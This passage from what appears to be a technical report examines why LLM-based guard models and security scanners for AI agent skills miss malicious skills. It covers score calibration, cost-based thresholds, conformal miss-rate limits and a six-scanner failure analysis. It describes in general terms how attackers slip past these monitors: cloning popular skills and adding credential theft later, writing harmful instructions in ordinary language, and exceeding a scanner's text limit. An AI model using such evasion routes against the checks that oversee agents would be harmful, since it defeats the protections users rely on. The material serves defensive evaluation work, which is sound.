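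Independence is doubtful because attackers publish in bulk. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 54.1% of their confirmed malicious skills to a single actor, who used one template to impersonate well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and describes them as the product of a few large campaigns. After Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, 193 remained. Harmless skills also cluster by publisher. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) found an average of 1.7 listings per publisher in its ClawHub sample and 4.1 in its sample from SkillsMP, another marketplace.

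Someone who installs 50 skills has at most about a 3.8% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, whether or not malicious skills cluster. That limit is the sum of the individual chances (50 × 0.075%). If malicious skills do cluster, the chance is lower, but a person who has one is more likely to have several.

Clustering matters more to the registry. Suppose all 100 malicious skills are copies of one template, and the scanner gives every copy the same verdict. If it has a 7% chance of missing the template, the average number of skills that get through is still 7, but the actual number is always either 0 or 100.

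The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to install any passed skill. Attackers try to make their skills popular, so the malicious share of installs can be much higher than the malicious share of listings. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign on skills.sh in which one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, counting repeat installs by the same user. If the 7 malicious skills that pass in the example accounted for 2% of all installs, the risk per install would be about 27 times the false omission rate.

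The same campaign also shows that an installed skill may differ from the one the scanner examined. The attackers cloned existing skills, waited until the harmless copies had collected downloads, and then added code to steal credentials. A pass for the first version was correct but gave no information about the later one.

### When a low false omission rate is enough

A person who wants to install one skill may reply that they only need the false omission rate. They can't act on the other 9,999 submissions, and if 99.9% of passed skills are safe, the number of threats the scanner missed elsewhere makes no difference to them.

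This is right if the rate applies to the skill in question and the possible loss is modest. Suppose a malicious skill would cost the user $10,000. The expected loss is about $7.50 after a pass from skill-vetter, $93 after a pass from the static engine and $100 without a scan. If the skill is worth $200 to the user, installing it makes sense in all three cases. The low risk justifies installing the skill but doesn't show that the scan helped, because the user would have made the same choice without it. If the skill is worth $50, only a pass from skill-vetter justifies installing it, so the likelihood ratio affects the decision.

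The reply fails when the person has a particular reason to suspect a skill, as with the stranger's link, because the registry's average rate of malicious skills no longer applies. It is also weaker when the agent has access to a company's production systems. If a malicious skill could cause $10 million in damage, the expected loss after a pass from skill-vetter is still about $7,500 per skill.

Even when the reply is right for a user, it depends on a prevalence that nobody has measured and that attackers can change. If malicious submissions rose from 100 to 2,000 among the same 9,900 harmless ones, about 1,850 of them would pass the static engine and 140 would pass skill-vetter. The false omission rate would rise to about 16% for the engine and 1.5% for skill-vetter. A user who had seen only the earlier figures, 99.07% and 99.92%, would have little reason to expect such different results.

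## Correcting the scores and choosing a threshold

An operator who finds that a validator is overconfident can often correct its scores without retraining the model. Usually, the operator uses labelled items to fit a formula that converts each raw score into a more accurate probability. The operator must then choose the probability of harm at which to flag an item, based on how serious misses and false alarms are.

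### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant T before softmax turns them into probabilities. For a validator with two possible verdicts and a stated confidence p, this amounts to

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A T above 1 moves every confidence score towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves every score away from 50%. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the method for calibration, choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled items outside the training data. The method needs few labels because it fits only one number.

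In Hu's tests, the best T for Qwen2.5-32B was 5.9. A stated confidence of 99% has a logit of 4.6. Dividing that by 5.9 gives 0.78, which corresponds to a corrected confidence of about 69%. A stated 99.99% becomes 83%. The model would have to state about 99.9998% for the corrected figure to be 90%.

Dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the verdict stays the same, and an operator who acts on the more probable answer gets the same misses and false alarms as before. The order of the items doesn't change either.

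| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Scaling each model's scores with a single temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. After the correction, OLMo still misses 54% of harmful items and Llama still flags 85% of harmless ones. Llama has the largest remaining calibration error, probably because its scores are so heavily biased towards one verdict. Temperature scaling can shrink this bias but can't shift the scores towards the other verdict.

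Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this 20 times. Both halves came from the same seven datasets, so the results show how well the method works on familiar content.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which can correct a lean towards one verdict. If z is the raw logit for harm, then

corrected probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

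The parameter a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them all in one direction. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Because of the shift, Platt scaling can change verdicts. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an item with a raw 20% probability of harm moves to 58%, so a validator with a 50% threshold would now flag it. The ranking by probability of harm stays the same as long as a is positive.

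According to *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, Platt scaling suits small samples. It works best when the raw scores within each class are normally distributed with the same variance, which is often untrue when one class is rare. It can also fail on very small samples. Afrin and Shihab fitted it to 24 answers at a time, and in 20.3% of fits the slope *a* fell below 0.01, which gives every item almost the same probability, as with the constant-score validator.

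Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It looks for corrected probabilities q_i that never fall as the raw score rises and that minimise

Σ (y_i − q_i)²

where y_i is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. The program finds them with the same merging of neighbouring groups that Dimitriadis and colleagues use to set bins. If four equal groups have harm rates of 5%, 30%, 20% and 60%, the corrected probabilities are 5%, 25%, 25% and 60%.

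This flexibility requires more data because isotonic regression overfits small samples. Scikit-learn's documentation recommends it only above roughly 1,000 items. Even that may be too few for a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten malicious skills. If the lowest-scoring group happens to contain none, the method gives new skills with scores in that range a 0% probability of harm. Merging groups also creates ties, which makes the ranking coarser.

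A less flexible method can be more accurate. For one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, cut it to 0.050.

None of these methods can separate items that have the same raw score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used language models to detect phishing and spam in 39,935 emails. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability, it returned only 11 different values. They wanted a threshold with at most 1% false alarms, but the raw scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression all led to the same cutoff, with 4.0% false alarms.

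### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labelled items. The operator gives the model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each verdict. For every real item, the operator divides each verdict's probability by the same verdict's probability for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as subtracting the blank input's logit from the item's logit.

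The method assumes that the model should rate a blank input as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That is doubtful for a guard model, because a blank prompt is harmless. WildGuard gives it a 99.5% probability of being safe, or odds of 199 to 1. A prompt with a 90% probability of being safe has odds of 9 to 1. The correction divides 9 by 199, which lowers that probability to about 4%. It therefore flags many prompts that would otherwise pass.

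*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.001 on the plain HarmBench prompts but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so one would expect the drop there if the corrected model flags nearly everything.

The other five guards improved on prompts by 0.002 to 0.029 on average. On responses, the correction raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards, including MD-Judge's, which rose from 0.114 to 0.333.

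The researchers also tested batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the model's average output on a batch of unlabelled items. It tends to make the two verdicts equally common, which is a mistake if the batch isn't evenly split. On a set of plainly harmful requests, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249. A registry with 1% malicious skills would have the opposite imbalance, and the method could correct for the rarity of threats as if it were bias.

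### Whether corrections transfer to other tasks

A correction that works on one kind of content often does little for another. The same guard study fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous, and then applied it to the other datasets. On XSTest, the first Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094. Across the other six prompt datasets, each guard's average ECE changed by at most 0.01, falling for three guards and rising for three. The same temperatures worked somewhat better on responses, where ECE fell for eight of nine guards, by at most 0.033.

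Among language-model judges, simpler corrections transferred better. The table compares the corrections in Afrin and Shihab's 448 transfers between domains:

| Correction for the small judges | Mean Brier score | Transfers that made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling from another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from another domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature from another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
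| Temperature from 16 labelled answers in the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Even the best correction barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. It removed much of the damage from overconfidence, but the scores still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Weighting the old answers to resemble the new ones didn't help, because the texts from different domains had almost nothing in common.

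The error can also change direction. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier mostly on ordinary statements and then tested it on commands written like jailbreaks. For items that did involve crime, the average probability it gave to that category fell from 83% on familiar text to 19% on the new prompts. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on familiar text raised the average F1 score across five categories only from 0.18 to 0.22. Thresholds chosen using the new prompts' labels gave an average F1 score of 0.60, but that figure is optimistic because they were tested on the same prompts.

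Using labels from the new prompts created another problem for the final version of the classifier. Crime was present in 97% of these prompts, which left almost no safe examples for fitting the threshold, and the resulting threshold flagged every safe text. After Górski and colleagues refitted the threshold on a set that included safe texts, the classifier flagged 5.5% of the safe texts, but its F1 score on the jailbreak-style prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

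More elaborate methods can also do worse on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when moved between two sets of maths problems. The probe that Radharapu and colleagues trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.025 on the correctness tasks it was trained for and 0.067 on RewardBench. The judge's own written confidence had a lower ECE on RewardBench, at 0.045.

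An operator with a new kind of traffic should label some of it, even if only a few dozen items, and start by fitting a single temperature to correct the scores. A few dozen items are too few to fit a more flexible curve, or to show reliably whether the corrected scores are calibrated.

### Adjusting for a different prevalence

If only the share of harmful items has changed, the operator can correct the scores without new labels. The likelihood ratio of each score stays the same, so only the odds for the whole population need replacing:

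new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

where π is the prevalence. Suppose a validator calibrated on a balanced test set gives an item a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In a registry where 1% of items are harmful, the new odds are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.091, which is a probability of about 8%.

For Qwen2.5-32B, temperature scaling on Hu's balanced items lowers a stated confidence of 99% to 69%. After a further correction for 1% prevalence, a flag with that confidence has only about a 2% chance of being right, while a pass has a 99.5% chance. These figures assume that the temperature correction is accurate for flags and passes separately.

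The formula also assumes that scores within each class, harmful and harmless, have the same distribution in both settings. If a registry starts to receive a new kind of malicious skill, or if the harmless items in the test set were unusually difficult, the likelihood ratios change and the formula gives the wrong answer.

Afrin and Shihab tested this assumption. In simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, adjusting for the known shares improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. Estimating the new share from unlabelled scores instead improved it to 0.214. In 49% of real domain transfers, adjusting with this estimate gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores did.

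Uncertainty about the prevalence makes the corrected figure uncertain too. For the two registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, plausible prevalences ranged from 0.16% to about 4%. Over that range, the 90% from a balanced test set becomes anything from 1.4% to 27%.

### A threshold based on costs

After this adjustment, few items in a registry have a probability of harm above 50%, but a threshold of 50% makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same. If p is the probability of harm, passing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

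p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for holding an item is a 1/101 probability of harm, or just under 1%. An item judged 98% safe should be held, because passing it has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, in units of one false alarm, while holding it has an expected loss of 0.98. At a prevalence of 1%, even an unscanned item is slightly above the threshold, so the validator should pass only items whose scan lowers the probability of harm.

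The formula requires a probability calibrated at the registry's own prevalence. It assigns no loss to correct verdicts and allows the loss from errors to differ between items, so a skill with access to a company's production systems should have a lower threshold than one that can only look up the weather.

Costs also help in choosing between validators. Hu compares them by their expected cost per item, in units of one false alarm:

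R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. At 1% prevalence and λ = 10, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the models Hu compared, about 0.15 against 0.19 for Qwen2.5-32B, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. Both models raise so many false alarms that passing everything without a validator would give a lower weighted error of 0.10.

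At λ = 100, the order changes, with losses of 0.27 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.64 for OLMo and 1.00 for passing everything. Hu's benchmark includes many harmless items chosen to be difficult, so the models may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. An operator should still include "no validator" as an option when making this comparison, using error rates measured on its own items.

### Sending uncertain items to people

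Many operators let the validator decide the items it is confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. Coverage is the share of items that the validator decides alone. Hu measured the error rate among those items at three levels of coverage:

| Model | All items | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% | Reduction from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 68% |
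| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 23% |

Reviewing the least confident half of the items cut Gemma's error rate on the rest from 0.173 to 0.084. OLMo's fell only to 0.247, so about one in four of its most confident verdicts was still wrong. Review helps more when confidence scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones well. Temperature scaling doesn't improve this separation, because the same items still have the lowest scores.

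These error rates combine misses and false alarms. For OLMo, more than half of the errors in the confident half must be misses, since the model raises too few false alarms to account for half of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, the 600 most confident included 30 that passed harmful items. Reviewers could check all of the other 400 without finding any of the 30, because a review of low-confidence verdicts doesn't include confident misses.

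Reviewing by confidence alone also ignores the costs. If a review costs C_review and reviewers are always right, an item is worth reviewing when

C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_false alarm

With costs of 0.2 for a review, 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, reviewers should see every item with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 80%. Most of that range is below 50%, where an ordinary threshold would pass the item. Even an item that the validator scores as 99% likely to be safe would be worth a review. A harmful item that it scores at a 0.1% probability of harm would still pass without review.

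### Setting a limit on the miss rate

Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. It needs a set of confirmed harmful items that weren't used to train or tune the validator, but the scores don't have to be calibrated. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses this method to control how often a camera-based alarm misses a fire.

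For a limit α and n harmful items, the operator picks the highest threshold at which

(misses among the n items + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 malicious skills and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them, since (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) is 5%. The added 1 stands for the next malicious skill. If that skill comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking by score, and it passes only if it lands in one of the lowest ten. A 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful items, and a 1% limit at least 99. With fewer, the operator can meet the limit only by flagging everything.

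The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 skills that the operator might have collected. If the scores have no ties, about 46% of those sets produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%. An operator who wants 95% certainty that the true miss rate is below 5% must choose a threshold that misses no more than four of the 199. The fire-alarm paper describes such a method, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm.

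The limit also applies to the miss rate across all types of threat combined. If 90% of the malicious skills are copies of one template that the validator always catches, the validator could miss half of the others and still have an overall miss rate of 5%.

Setting a low limit on one kind of error usually increases the other. Bista and colleagues used the same technique to limit false alarms to 1%. Claude's false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, so the nearest permitted threshold was much too strict, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. They concluded that they would not use GPT-4o with those scores for this purpose.

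Limiting misses leads to more false alarms. A validator that scores many malicious skills the same as harmless ones can meet a strict limit only by flagging most of what it receives. Accounting for the limit during training can reduce these false alarms. In tests on images of tumours, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduced the false-positive rate by 23–42% on average while controlling the share of tumour that the model missed.

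All of these guarantees assume that the new items and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one population. In the email study, a classifier calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection had a false alarm rate of 2.1% on another, twice the limit. If the two populations differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in any event's probability between them), the guaranteed limit rises from α to α + ε.

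The assumption is harder to defend for misses than for false alarms, because attackers choose what the harmful items look like. Suppose 30% of new malicious skills use a technique absent from the calibration set, and the scanner passes all of them. Even if it still misses only 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 33.5%. The operator can't recalibrate for the new technique until someone has found examples of it. A calibration set made up of threats that earlier scans caught has the same bias from the start, because it leaves out the threats those scans missed.

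## Why security scanners miss threats while reporting high confidence

A threshold acts only on the findings and scores that reach it. In tests of skill scanners, many threats produced no finding, and many others produced one but still passed. The most detailed evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who traced six scanners' misses to the stage at which each threat dropped out.

### A test of six scanners

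Four of the six scanners are the open-source tools that public skill registries run, and the other two come from the community. ClawHub's static engine and skillscan-security use only fixed rules. skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard use a language model as an agent to examine the files. Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector can run on rules alone or with a language model added. The researchers tested Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 in every mode that needs a language model, bringing the total to 16 configurations.

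The test set has 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Two contain "wild" skills from public registries, and five contain skills that researchers built for testing. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates and checked the labels of the wild skills by hand. They counted a skill as malicious only if it showed intent to compromise its user, and left out skills that were risky but not malicious or whose intent was unclear. Real traffic includes these borderline skills, so it is probably harder to judge than this test set.

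The last two columns show the miss rates on the two wild datasets. MalWild has 95 malicious skills from the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, and the other has 148 from *MalSkillBench*.

| Scanner | Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, MalWild | Miss rate, MalSkillBench wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static engine | none | 92.6% | 0% | 100% | 58.8% |
| skillscan-security | none | 14.9% | 50.4% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
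| Cisco's skill-scanner | none | 63.9% | 12.0% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.9% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 16.6% | 61.1% | 1.4% |
| SkillSpector | none | 48.0% | 17.3% | 4.2% | 58.8% |
| | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 54.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
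| | DeepSeek-V4 | 7.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 12.5% | 13.6% | 27.4% | 16.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 90.5% | 20.9% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 52.6% | 6.8% |

Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner cuts its miss rate from 63.9% to between 4.9% and 11.9%. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. SkillSpector's miss rate is 31.3% with Qwen3.6 and 5.8% with GPT-5.4, so a passing result that names the scanner but not the model doesn't show which miss rate applies. A more expensive model isn't always more accurate overall. Skill-vetter cost about $0.51 per skill with GPT-5.4 and about $0.001 with Qwen3.6. With GPT-5.4, it missed slightly fewer threats but flagged almost five times as many harmless skills.

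The rates leave out failed scans. Scans by skillscan-security failed on 53 skills, and the published counts imply that all 53 were malicious. If a registry had let skills through after a failed scan, its miss rate with this scanner would have been 20.0% instead of 14.9%.

### Weaker results on wild skills

Eleven of the twelve configurations with a language model missed a larger share of the malicious skills in MalWild than of those in the whole test set. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 missed 86 of the 95 malicious skills in MalWild, nearly half of its 179 misses overall. Its overall miss rate was 20.2%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not expect it to miss so many in MalWild.

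The researchers explain that attacks in the synthetic datasets follow patterns chosen in advance and differ clearly from harmless skills. Wild skills come from many authors, and malicious and harmless ones often behave alike. *SKILLLITE* reports a similar drop for its own detector, which had F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks but 0.807 on a third, made from confirmed wild skills. The third benchmark comes from the same study as MalWild, so the two results are not independent.

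Six of the twelve configurations did better on the second wild dataset than on the whole test set, and six did worse, so wild skills are not always harder to catch. The samples are also small. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 12 of the 95 skills in MalWild, a miss rate with a 95% interval of 7% to 21%.

### Where the threats dropped out

Yang and colleagues compared each missed threat with the scanner's report and logs. They counted 3,178 misses, where a skill that a scanner missed with three models counts as three misses. The table leaves out 65 cases where the benchmark's label was wrong and four where the scanner had excluded the relevant file.

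| Scanner | Misses | Never identified | Identified but graded too low | Identified, then dismissed | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules only** | | | | | |
| ClawHub's static engine | 812 | 802 | 10 | 0 | 1.2% |
| skillscan-security | 119 | 92 | 27 | 0 | 22.7% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 560 | 426 | 134 | 0 | 23.9% |
| SkillSpector | 421 | 282 | 139 | 0 | 33.0% |
| **With a language model** | | | | | |
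| Cisco's skill-scanner | 185 | 66 | 119 | 0 | 64.3% |
| SkillSpector | 446 | 134 | 203 | 109 | 70.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 47 | 28 | 324 | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | 0 | 151 | 90.4% |

Without a language model, the scanners failed to identify the threat in 84% of their misses. With one, they identified the threat in 78% of their misses (64.3% to 90.4%, depending on the scanner) but still let the skill through. The language model finds many threats that the rules overlook, so the remaining misses are more often failures to act on a finding.

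### Content that the scanner never read

Cisco's scanner limits how much text it gives the language model. In 39 of the 66 cases where the scanner never identified the threat despite having a model, the skill's instructions exceeded the limit and the model did not receive them. These cases make up about a fifth of all misses with the model enabled. The model's assessment of such a skill covers only the part it received.

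ClawHub has published passes for skills whose files the reviewing model did not have. The audit on the *Deep Research* page rates the skill benign because the other scans were clean and there was no reason to escalate, but it also notes that the skill's files were not in the workspace. The *Fundamental Analysis* page calls another skill apparently safe to install, although that skill's text was also unavailable. The pages report clean results from 63 of 63 and 64 of 64 antivirus vendors. Those vendors mainly look for known malware, so their agreement is little help in judging instructions that the model never read.

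A scanner can report a review as incomplete when it cannot analyze some of the content. The November 2026 audit on ClawHub's *Pinclaw* (2026) page, for a plugin whose files the model could not read, advises users to treat the result as "an incomplete review rather than a clean bill of health". According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3*, a later version than the one tested, unusable responses from the language model now show up as incomplete analysis. OpenClaw goes further and rejects skills that contain one type of file that AI-Infra-Guard cannot inspect.

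Rejecting skills that a scanner cannot read can also block harmless ones. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms and attributed 175 of them (6%) to content that the scanner could not fully inspect. They recommend treating such gaps as uncertainty, which requires a result other than "safe" or "malicious".

### Behaviour that no rule covers

In the rules-only modes, 1,120 misses occurred because the scanner had no rule for the behaviour or because its rule did not match the way the author had implemented it. One skill, for example, gave its author lasting access to the user's machine. SkillSpector had a rule that caught this, but Cisco's scanner did not.

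Another 482 misses involved harmful requests in ordinary language, with no command for a rule to match. One of the synthetic datasets consists largely of skills like these. Using rules alone, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in that dataset, and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. With Qwen3.6 added, Cisco's scanner caught 96.8% and SkillSpector caught 64.5%.

A scanner that uses a language model can still miss threats. SkillSpector's model is instructed to leave certain patterns to the fixed rules, so if the rules miss one, the scanner doesn't report it. Koc and colleagues list similar blind spots for each type of scanner in ClawHub's pipeline. Antivirus engines do not assess the instructions a skill gives an agent, fixed rules lack the context to judge a skill's purpose, and SkillSpector does not observe how a skill behaves when it runs.

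### Threats graded too low to block

In 660 misses, the scanner reported the malicious behaviour but gave it too low a severity or score to block the skill. The skill passed even though the finding may have been correct and any confidence attached to it may have been well calibrated.

Raising a finding's severity so that it blocks a skill would catch more threats but also reject more harmless skills. For example, skillscan-security reported undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. In a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, a skill with this finding would have about a 1.6% chance of being malicious.

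### Threats that the model found and dismissed

The commonest failure in the modes with a language model was that the scanner found the threat and then decided that it was no reason to block. Skill-vetter did this in 151 misses and AI-Infra-Guard in 324, for these reasons:

| Reason for dismissing the finding | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The files contain no code that carries out the instruction | 92 | 90 |
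| The problem concerns content quality or is outside the scanner's scope | 20 | 120 |
| The behaviour does no direct harm | 20 | 65 |
| The skill is acceptable once the user has fixed the problem | 19 | 0 |
| The behaviour is legitimate | 0 | 20 |
| The final report omits the finding without explanation | 0 | 29 |

In many of these decisions, the scanner judged a skill by the standards of ordinary software. A missing script would make a conventional program harmless, but an agent can carry out a written instruction without a script. The 19 conditional passes show a reporting problem. The scanner warned users to remove the danger before installing the skill, but its verdict did not block the unmodified skill, so anyone who read only the verdict would have missed the warning.

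Etteib and colleagues found the same weakness in their own detector. A small model selects the passages most likely to influence an agent, and a larger model then judges them. The ten selected passages included the attack for about 20 of the 21 malicious test skills, but the larger model flagged only 12 skills. The researchers had set the threshold so that no harmless skill in their calibration data would trigger it, which probably explains some of the missed attacks.

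Better instructions can help scanners catch some of these threats. Yang and colleagues told skill-vetter not to dismiss attacks for the reasons that had led to earlier misses, and added guidance on recognising harmless behaviour. They tested the new instructions on 154 malicious skills from SkillSafetyBench, a dataset they had not used to write them. Average misses fell from 52 to 32 with GPT-5.4 and from 103 to 65 with DeepSeek-V4, but rose from 109 to 114 with Qwen3.6. GPT-5.4, which did best, still missed about a fifth of the threats.

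### How filters against false alarms produce confident passes

Scanners have good reason to dismiss findings, because most findings are not attacks. In the 84,560 SkillSpector audits that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub, the scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. If 1% of all the audited skills were malicious, at most one warning in 46 could be right. Scanners for conventional code also raise many false alarms. *Memoir* (2026), which presents a method for recognising recurring false alarms, cites studies in which false-positive rates often exceeded 50% on real projects.

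SkillSpector's review step filters out findings with a confidence below 0.6 before the scanner adds up the points. Suppose a skill has three independent findings, each with a well-calibrated 50% chance of being a real attack. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The filter removes all three, so the skill gets the recommendation "safe" and a score of 0, the same score as a skill in which the scanner found nothing.

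A minimum confidence of 0.6 also implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If blocking depends on a single finding, 0.6 is the right threshold only when a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, but a registry would normally consider the miss far worse.

Across the whole test set, adding Qwen3.6 to SkillSpector reduced both false alarms and misses, because the model adds findings as well as removing them. On the MalWild dataset, however, the rules alone caught 91 of 95 malicious skills, while the version with Qwen3.6 caught only 46. The published scores imply that both versions flagged four of the 34 harmless skills in that dataset, so adding the model increased misses there without reducing false alarms.

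With GPT-5.4, the same scanner caught 94 of the 95. A cutoff of 0.6 is therefore stricter for some models than for others, because each model produces its scores in its own way. In total, 109 misses were skills that SkillSpector had blocked using rules alone but passed when it also used a model, most of them with Qwen3.6.

Cisco's scanner lets its language model add findings or raise their severity, but not remove what the rules have found. This prevents the model from wrongly cancelling a block, but also from correcting a false alarm. Adding a model raised the scanner's false-alarm rate from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%. ClawHub likewise did not let its model overrule the signs of prompt injection in the ClawLens plugin.

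Extra evidence can have the same effect as a filter. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave one language-model system different kinds of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Misses among 80 | False alarms among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the skill | 26 | 21 |
| Text and results of fixed rules | 52 | 3 |
| Text and records from a test run | 17 | 5 |
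| All three | 12 | 5 |

Adding the rule results nearly eliminated false alarms but doubled missed threats. An operator who looked only at false alarms would have considered this a great success. Adding records from running the skill in a restricted environment reduced both kinds of error, probably because the records showed what the skill tried to do.

### Verdicts that change between runs

A threat may also pass because of chance. In the three runs that Yang and colleagues made with Qwen3.6, every scanner changed some verdicts on every dataset, most often on MalWild:

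| Scanner | Skills with a changed verdict, MalWild | Other six datasets | F1 on MalWild (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 16.3% | 1.2–6.3% | 0.899 ± 0.010 |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% | 2.5–11.0% | 0.888 ± 0.020 |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 11.7–42.2% | 0.654 ± 0.027 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 11.2–31.9% | 0.729 ± 0.061 |

The F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.02 or less in 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset. The score can stay this stable while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a scanner decides each of 100 malicious skills by tossing a coin. It will usually catch between 45 and 55 in each run, so its miss rate looks steady. But over three runs, about 75 of the skills will receive both a pass and a flag.

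If a scanner flags a skill with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that three verdicts don't all agree is 3p(1 − p), which is at most 75%. AI-Infra-Guard's 64.3% on MalWild is close to that maximum. A scanner that gave every skill a 69% chance of one verdict and a 31% chance of the other would produce about the same figure. In practice, some verdicts are probably stable and others are close to a coin toss.

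If a scanner passes a skill on one run and flags it on another, one of the verdicts is wrong. A scanner that reported 95% confidence in both would be overconfident about that skill, even if its confidence scores were well calibrated on average. Reducing the model's randomness only partly helps. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which Cisco's scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

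An operator can run the scanner several times and block a skill if any run flags it. This reduces chance misses but also gives harmless skills more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### Other evaluations of skill scanners

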